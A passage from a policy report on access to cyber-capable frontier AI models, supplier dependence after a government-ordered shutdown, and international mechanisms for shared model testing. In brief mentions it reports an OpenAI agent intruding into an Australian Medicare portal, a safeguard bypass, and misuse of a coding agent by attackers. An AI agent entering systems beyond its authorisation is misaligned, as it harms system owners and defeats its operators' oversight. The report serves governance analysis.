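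Some security researchers switched to studying other companies' code after Glasswing began. Attackers have less reason to switch, because they can still use an old flaw against anyone who has not patched it.

General breach counts cannot settle the question. Aldasoro and colleagues show that reported data breaches were already rising in 2025, before Mythos appeared, and warn that the data contain little information about which tools the attackers used. A better test would count victims instead of flaws, comparing similar suppliers with and without access, before and after April 2026, to see whether attacks on those without access rose by more than the general increase. On the evidence above, it is plausible but unproven that attackers shift to suppliers without access. If they do not, the hospital is better off with seven protected suppliers than with none.

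### When access disappears overnight

Losing a model is a different danger from never having had one, because an organisation may have come to rely on it. When the American letter of 12 June led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The order applied to the developer, so customers of different cloud platforms lost access at the same time, and companies that had paid for a second cloud provider as a precaution got no benefit from it. This account relies on a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance and does not give the number of businesses affected.

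There is less evidence about essential services. The British MP Alistair Carns wrote that hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model when it was shut off, according to the trade publication CXM (2026). This is one politician's claim, and hospitals that were still piloting the model probably did not yet depend on it for patient care. Within days of the shutdown, William Wright, who runs the security firm Closed Door Security, told Poireault that he expected it to cause a "huge logistical problem" for any partners in critical industries.

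The damage was probably limited because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic kept its other models running. The effect on Project Glasswing is less clear. The ESRB described it as "effectively halted", but Anthropic's announcement, taken literally, left Mythos Preview available, so partners may have lost only the newest model. The German Marshall Fund found that trust between European and American cyber teams survived the episode, thanks to years of joint work. Shutting down a model that security teams had used daily for a year would be a much harder test.

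Continuity plans typically prepare for a supplier's technical fault or bankruptcy. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the plans had not allowed for a supplier that is working normally but is legally barred from serving its customers. The supplier cannot fix that problem, and customers' contracts usually gave them no remedy. After the shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check how deeply they had built the models into their tools and whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

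Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and an open-weight model as a fallback. They advise organisations to keep their own copy of the weights and enough computing power to run them, because a government or company can also close a download site or hosted service. They also recommend contracts that require notice and a transition period, and regular tests of switching to the backup. Two American suppliers would have been enough in June, when GPT-5.5 stayed available, but not if the US government had restricted every comparable model.

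Organisations also need to prepare the backup before an attack. A security team that tests exploits with Anthropic's model may need OpenAI's separate approval to do the same work there, and it cannot count on getting that approval in the first hours of an attack. Extra suppliers cost money, though Woodward and Rogoyski note that unstable prices and rapid changes in models have already led many organisations to use several. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 likewise tells American national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep control of how their own systems operate.

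### Would wider access arm attackers?

Giving the last three suppliers the model would lower the hospital's risk in the example from 12.3% to 9.6% if nothing leaked, but it would also give attackers three more sets of accounts to steal. If leaks helped attackers enough to raise the risk at every supplier from 1% to more than about 1.3%, the gain would disappear. Such a leak could easily come from a small supplier with poor password security, the kind that wider access would add.

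This is a good reason to check applicants' security and watch for stolen accounts, but a weaker reason to exclude whole countries, because a careless American supplier can leak access as easily as a careless Portuguese one. Attackers also do not always need a restricted model. The Chinese state-linked campaign of 2025 misused an ordinary commercial coding agent. Aldasoro and colleagues want defenders to get frontier models before attackers do. Careful vetting is compatible with that goal as long as it takes no longer than attackers need to catch up.

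### The value of variety

Variety can limit the damage from a single failure. Suppose all ten of the hospital's suppliers use the same remote-access program, and there is a 2% chance that attackers find a flaw in it and break into all ten. The hospital then has a 2% chance of losing every supplier at once. With ten separate systems, each with a 2% risk, that chance is practically zero, but the chance of at least one breach rises from 2% to 18.3%. Variety therefore makes a total collapse much less likely but small breaches more frequent. The hospital is better off with variety if it can manage without one supplier for a week, but worse off if a single breach can spread as NotPetya did.

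The same reasoning applies to defensive models. Ten suppliers that all search their code with Mythos may all miss the same flaws, and the events of June showed that they could all lose access to it on the same evening. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Microsoft and the other companies that defended open weights in July argued that a few closed models create single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Several of these companies have a commercial interest in open models, but their argument does not depend on that interest.

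Different national rules can also give some protection. The June letter could not disable Chinese weights already downloaded, and a restriction from Beijing would not have disabled GPT-5.5. This is a reason to have several sources of good tools, but it does not justify rules that leave a supplier without any or stop a researcher from warning a foreign coordinator about a flaw, since neither makes anyone's systems more varied.

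### Old weaknesses

Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski call dependence on foreign models more a future danger than an immediate one. Ransomware attacks caused a national emergency in Costa Rica in 2022, before frontier models could do this kind of work. The three suppliers in the example may be weak because they never changed their default passwords. If so, a model that finds subtle flaws in code would help them little, and access to Mythos would explain little of the difference between 1% and 5%.

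AI makes old weaknesses more dangerous, because attackers can search for them more easily and in more places at once. But the remedies do not depend on a frontier model. The hospital can require its suppliers to install patches and protect their accounts. It can also limit what each supplier's login can reach and separate its networks, so that an intruder who enters through the billing company cannot get to the patient records. These measures might not change the 20.1% chance that some supplier is breached, but they would make a breach much less likely to stop the hospital's work.

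## Mechanisms for coordinating access and standards

Some problems need agreements among governments or companies. A hospital can separate its own networks, but it cannot make the US government license a model, the EU accept a British test, or a foreign developer report an intrusion. The table compares the main agreements by who belongs, what they can decide, whether they are binding, and which of four problems they address: access to models, recognition of tests, warning of incidents, or export control.

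| Mechanism | Members | What it can decide | Binding? | Problem addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing by UK AISI and CAISI | Britain and the United States | Which models to test together and what to publish | No | Recognition of tests |
| International network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Shared test methods | No | Recognition of tests |
| G7 | Seven large democracies, with the EU | Joint statements | No | Access, if it takes up a proposal from AI companies |
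| EU–US cyber security agreement | The EU and the United States | Whose certificates each side accepts | Not yet; the two sides have only promised to pursue it | Recognition of tests |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 countries, including Russia but not China | Common lists of controlled goods and software | Not legally; each member writes its own law | Export control |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | The United States and China | What information to exchange | No published duties | Warning of incidents |
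| White House Accord | The US government and six American companies | Companies' internal controls and audits | No | None of the four directly |

None of these entitles a foreign defender to use a model.

### Shared testing

The British and American institutes agreed to work together in April 2024, and later that year they tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, and both governments put their names to a single set of results. But neither institute can require a developer to take part, and either government can stop cooperating at any time.

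Joint testing is least assured for American models. Any customer could use Kimi K3, so the institutes did not need US permission to test it. The US government can obstruct testing of new American models, as it did in September when it asked developers to withhold them from AISI. Business Standard reports that a British official confirmed the request, and that its aim was to make sure the models were secure before partners received them. The White House reportedly withdrew the request within weeks, but it could make it again.

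A wider group of governments shares test methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. Chatham House calls it a loose network that was not designed for political action, and proposes strengthening it so it can share threat information and support cross-border rapid response teams.

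The people who test models don't usually remove attackers from a hospital's computer systems, so the second part of that proposal would need new staff or a link to national response teams. Cyber and intelligence agencies already publish joint international guidance, and connecting the testers to them would probably be quicker than building a second incident response service. The network is better suited to agreeing on how to run tests, because no authority can sensibly accept another's results without that agreement.

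### The G7 proposal

G7 leaders had a working lunch with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the June summit in Évian. The German Marshall Fund reports that the three companies jointly asked for a US-led international coalition to set binding rules for frontier AI. The rules would cover structured access to advanced models, chip controls that exclude adversaries, and cooperation on AI risks in cyber security, bioterrorism and intelligence.

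Of the current proposals, this one comes closest to addressing the problem of access, and it is meant to be binding. It would also put the United States, which shut off Fable 5, in charge. Allies might gain little unless Washington had to consult them before restricting a model they use, and the proposal leaves that open. Without such a requirement, allies would take on new rules and remain as exposed to a sudden cutoff by letter as they were in June.

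Allies could offer cooperation on chips in return for a say over access to frontier AI, though the G7 itself has no power to enforce such a bargain. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea play crucial roles in making chips and the machines that produce them, and argues that no credible export-control regime for frontier AI can work without them. This is right about chips, which a rival needs to build or run its own models, but too strong for models on American servers, which Washington switched off in June without any ally's help.

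### Recognition across the Atlantic

The EU and the United States committed to pursue a mutual recognition agreement on cyber security as part of their 2025 trade framework, known as the Turnberry deal. Such an agreement normally leaves each side's rules unchanged and lets laboratories on one side certify products for the other. Under the two sides' existing agreement, from 1998, an approved American laboratory can test goods such as telecoms equipment against European rules, and European authorities accept the certificate.

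A similar agreement on cyber security might let an American laboratory certify an Ohio company's router under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, sparing the company a second assessment in Europe. The agreement would not automatically cover evaluations of AI models, because negotiators have to specify which products and laboratories it includes. The German Marshall Fund suggests using the agreement as the anchor for a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, where officials could settle export-control disputes before they grow. The working group could not overrule the Commerce Department, but it would give European officials a known point of contact.

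### Why Wassenaar is slow

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded COCOM in 1996. Its members keep common lists of weapons and of civilian technology with military uses. Every member must consent to a change in the lists. Members normally settle changes at one meeting a year, and each then has to amend its own law. The German Marshall Fund argues that such regimes cannot keep up with AI because they require consensus, have a broad membership and update slowly.

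Wassenaar's attempt to control hacking tools supports that view. In 2013 members agreed to restrict software for building and operating "intrusion software". Security researchers objected that the wording could cover ordinary work, such as sending a foreign vendor an exploit to prove its router has a flaw. Members added exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response in 2017, and the American version took effect in 2022, nine years after the original decision. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth between annual meetings.

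Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and can block any change to its control lists. In 2024 the United States and several allies avoided this veto by adopting matching controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment outside those lists. The United States also waived its licence requirement for exports of these items to countries with equivalent controls. This method could suit frontier models better than Wassenaar does, since a small group can act within months and its members get easier access in return for controlling exports to others.

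Wassenaar's consensus rule has one attraction for a country worried about being cut off, because 42 governments could not have agreed on a new restriction in a single afternoon. However, each member can still impose extra controls of its own, so the rule would not have delayed the June letter.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi said in May that they would reopen government talks on AI safety, which had been on hold since 2024. The first dialogue took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry, as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Bessent had said beforehand that he wanted to discuss common risks and stop the two countries' systems from splitting apart. He said he expected the talks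 to cover both open-weight and closed models, according to 观察者网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios report.

On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the dialogue. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

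A quick call through an incident channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power utility by mistake. The utility would see an intrusion from American addresses and might reasonably suspect the US military. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who warned that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

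But an American official can only pass on what the company has told the government. OpenAI did not find out until August that its agent had entered an Australian Medicare portal in June. If the portal had been Chinese and Beijing had called in July, Washington could truthfully have denied knowing about the intrusion, but Beijing would have had little reason to believe it. The channel therefore needs a domestic rule that requires developers to report such intrusions promptly to their own government.

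It also needs a definition of an incident. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer the calls. On 2 October, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a likely agenda for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would discuss shared grades of risk, then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information and what the consequences of not reporting would be. The account also wanted more countries to have a voice. The list is sensible, and its length shows how much the September announcement left undecided.

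### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The officials' dialogue, a separate meeting, was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report published about a week earlier by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It remains unconfirmed whether the officials met that day or what they agreed, so the results of the leaders' meeting cannot be taken as results of the dialogue.

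The leaders' meeting produced two understandings. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted humans to be involved in all military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

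Neither understanding addresses who may use a cyber-capable model, or China's rule that vendors report flaws to the state within two days. The military understanding could still matter a great deal in a crisis, but it doesn't help civilian users, such as a clinic with a faulty router.

The United States and China kept competing over technology despite the talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. The two governments appear willing to discuss accidents while each tries to limit what the other can build.

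Pre-release testing is the most promising topic for the next round. Bessent said in November that he expected to exchange good practice on evaluating advanced models before release. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri for the Chinese outlet Caixin, likewise argues that the two countries should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could compare procedures without handing over any model. But the dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could end it.

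### Britain and the objection to global rules

Britain wants a broader arrangement. At the United Nations in September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a leading role for AISI in AI safety and told business leaders he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards". Britain is due to chair the G20 in 2027, which will give him a forum that includes the United States, China, India and the EU. But the G20, like the G7, works by consensus and cannot bind its members.

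Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". In Shenzhen he repeated that the United States opposed any globalist rules that would control or stifle the technology. But he accepts some coordination. He had just agreed to guardrails with Xi, and his Treasury Secretary had joined the June discussions at the G7 about global standards coordinated under American leadership. Washington seems to object mainly to rules that others could use to constrain it.

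A British proposal for a world regulator would therefore almost certainly fail. Burnham might get further with a common form for incident reports or a shared description of how to test a model, since neither limits what an American company may build. Britain's claim to be an "honest broker" is also weaker than it looks. AISI relies on American developers for most of the models it is known for testing, so Chinese officials may question how neutral it can be.

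### What companies have agreed among themselves

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that would rate safeguard failures much as severity scores already rate software flaws. A hospital still has to decide which flaws to patch, but severity scores give it the same starting point as everyone else.

A developer rating its own failure has a reason to choose a low rating. Interests can also overlap: Amazon's researchers found the June bypass, and Amazon is both a large investor in Anthropic and one of the companies helping to write the scale. CAISI or AISI could check the most serious ratings, which would give the scale more weight with officials.

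On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promise to govern themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

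An outside auditor might notice that a company was ignoring its own rules on, for example, reporting intrusions by its agents. That would help if the auditor could publish what it found or tell a government. But the accord does nothing for foreign defenders and does not make auditors' reports acceptable to the EU. No European or Chinese developer signed it.

### How governments could share one evaluation

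Mutual recognition is the most practical way to keep countries from each requiring their own test of the same model. Suppose a Californian developer plans to release a model in a month, and American, British and EU authorities all want to know whether the model can take over a defended company network. Under a recognition agreement, one of them would run the test and the other two would accept the result.

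The authorities would first have to agree on the test's simulated network, the number of attempts, the computing allowance and which safeguards to switch off. They would also need to share the testing software, because scores can differ between versions of the same benchmark, as GPT-5.5's did on two versions of ExploitBench.

The next step is secure handling. A record of a successful attack contains a working exploit and perhaps a flaw that no vendor knows about, so the three authorities should agree in advance who may read it and how soon the vendor must be told. They could run the test on the developer's servers to avoid copying the weights. One authority could run it while observers from the other two watched, which would reveal less than three separate tests.

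The host would then issue a report with the raw results, the exact version of the model and the state of its safeguards. The other two would accept the results as sound measurements but make their own decisions. This could work even though the American threshold is classified, because the NSA could apply it privately to British test results. However, the developer would not know in advance whether a British test would give the NSA everything it wanted.

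Finally, each authority would keep a right to retest, which it would need if the developer changed the model, someone found a serious bypass, or the result looked wrong. The agreement has to specify what "wrong" means, because the results of small tests vary by chance. If a model succeeds half the time on average and two laboratories each give it ten attempts, their results will differ by three or more successes in about 26% of cases. One might report 4 successes and the other 7 without either making a mistake. With 40 attempts each, a gap of the same proportion (12 or more) would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

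More attempts need not cost much. A run at AISI's hardest network cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so 40 runs would cost about $6,700. Time is the greater constraint because the median run took 15 hours, although a laboratory can do many runs at once.

A single agreement would also be simpler than many separate ones. Ten authorities would need 45 bilateral agreements to connect every pair. Three or four authorities with similar methods could start together and let others join once they had shown they could run the same test and keep the results safe.

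### Guarantees of access

Recognition would give a country evidence about a model but not access to it. Proposals to secure access fall into three groups: promises to supply models, notice before access is withdrawn, and capability that countries hold jointly.

A developer can commit by contract to serve a hospital for three years. That protects the hospital if the developer changes its strategy, but not if the government forbids the sale, as it did in June. Only the US government can offer a stronger guarantee. The Commerce Department could create a standing licence exception for vetted defenders in allied countries, much as it did in 2024 for exports to countries with matching controls. This guarantee would still be fairly weak, because the department can suspend or revoke its licence exceptions without notice. A treaty would be firmer but much harder to get, particularly from an administration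 that dislikes international constraints.

Agreeing to give notice before withdrawing access would be a smaller commitment for the United States. When the Commerce Department tightens its export rules on goods, it often lets shipments already in transit reach the customer. A similar rule for models could block new foreign accounts immediately but let approved hospitals and cyber agencies keep theirs for 30 days. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June, but its verification programme now collects the legal name and address of each organisation it approves, so the company could probably apply such a rule to those organisations.

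Thirty days would be too long if spies were using one of those accounts. The rule would need an emergency exception, and a government could abuse the exception by calling every case an emergency. Requiring the US government to give its reasons privately to the customer's government would limit the abuse without publishing the intelligence. Such a requirement would also have helped in June, when allied governments had to judge the danger from press reports and Anthropic's statements.

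The third group of proposals reduces the need for promises. Neighbouring countries could share computers, an open-weight model and a team of specialists, so that a hospital in Lisbon would have an alternative if it lost access to an American service. Sharing spreads the cost of hardware that few hospitals could afford alone. But countries that use the same software will often need help in the same week. If the shared centre can search three hospitals' systems at a time and twenty are under attack, its members will argue about who goes first unless they have agreed on the order beforehand. They should also require the host country not to cut the others off, because otherwise the other members would still depend on a foreign government for access.

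Countries that cooperate can also bargain together. Chatham House contrasts this with each country aligning on its own with the United States or China, perhaps by offering a company data or energy in return for access. Alignment can bring benefits, but it does not guarantee access to the newest model in a crisis. A bloc can appeal to interests it shares with developers, which want customers to trust them and want to avoid disruption that spreads through whole economies. This would work best on matters such as notice periods, where companies and foreign customers want much the same thing. It would do less to change a decision the US government made on security grounds.

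### The case against common standards

The companies that asked the G7 for binding rules already lead the market, so sceptics have good reason to ask whom the rules would help. OpenAI can afford secure servers, auditors and a team to deal with inspectors. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in sales, but only 0.025% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion.

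Limiting the rules to models above a published level of capability would address much of the concern about small developers, since most start-ups would be exempt. Mutual recognition of tests would also help small developers more than large ones, by letting them take one test instead of ten. The concern about open-weight models is harder to address. A standard that requires developers to be able to withdraw a model would in effect ban publishing its weights, however good its safeguards. Anyone drafting a common standard should have to say openly whether they intend this.

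Secrecy is the second concern. More testers mean more people who could leak a model's weaknesses, and a shared test could leak too. Developers might then train on it, deliberately or by accident. Irregular found that memorized code had helped GLM-5.3 in most of the successful runs it examined on one benchmark. The authorities could publish their method but keep the test networks private and replace them regularly. That should be enough among countries that already share intelligence, but not between the United States and China, because a detailed test of hacking ability could also serve as a guide to building it. Those two should probably share only incident warnings and general testing practice.

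The last objection is that countries will settle on the weakest rule. If one government wants 30 days to examine a new model, another wants 20 and a third will accept only 10, a body that works by consensus will end up with 10. The usual remedy is to treat the common rule as a minimum and let members ask for more. Under mutual recognition, however, a developer could take its model to the least demanding authority, and the others would have promised to accept that authority's report. The main protection against this is the right to retest. An authority that never used that right would soon be relying on whichever laboratory was easiest to satisfy.
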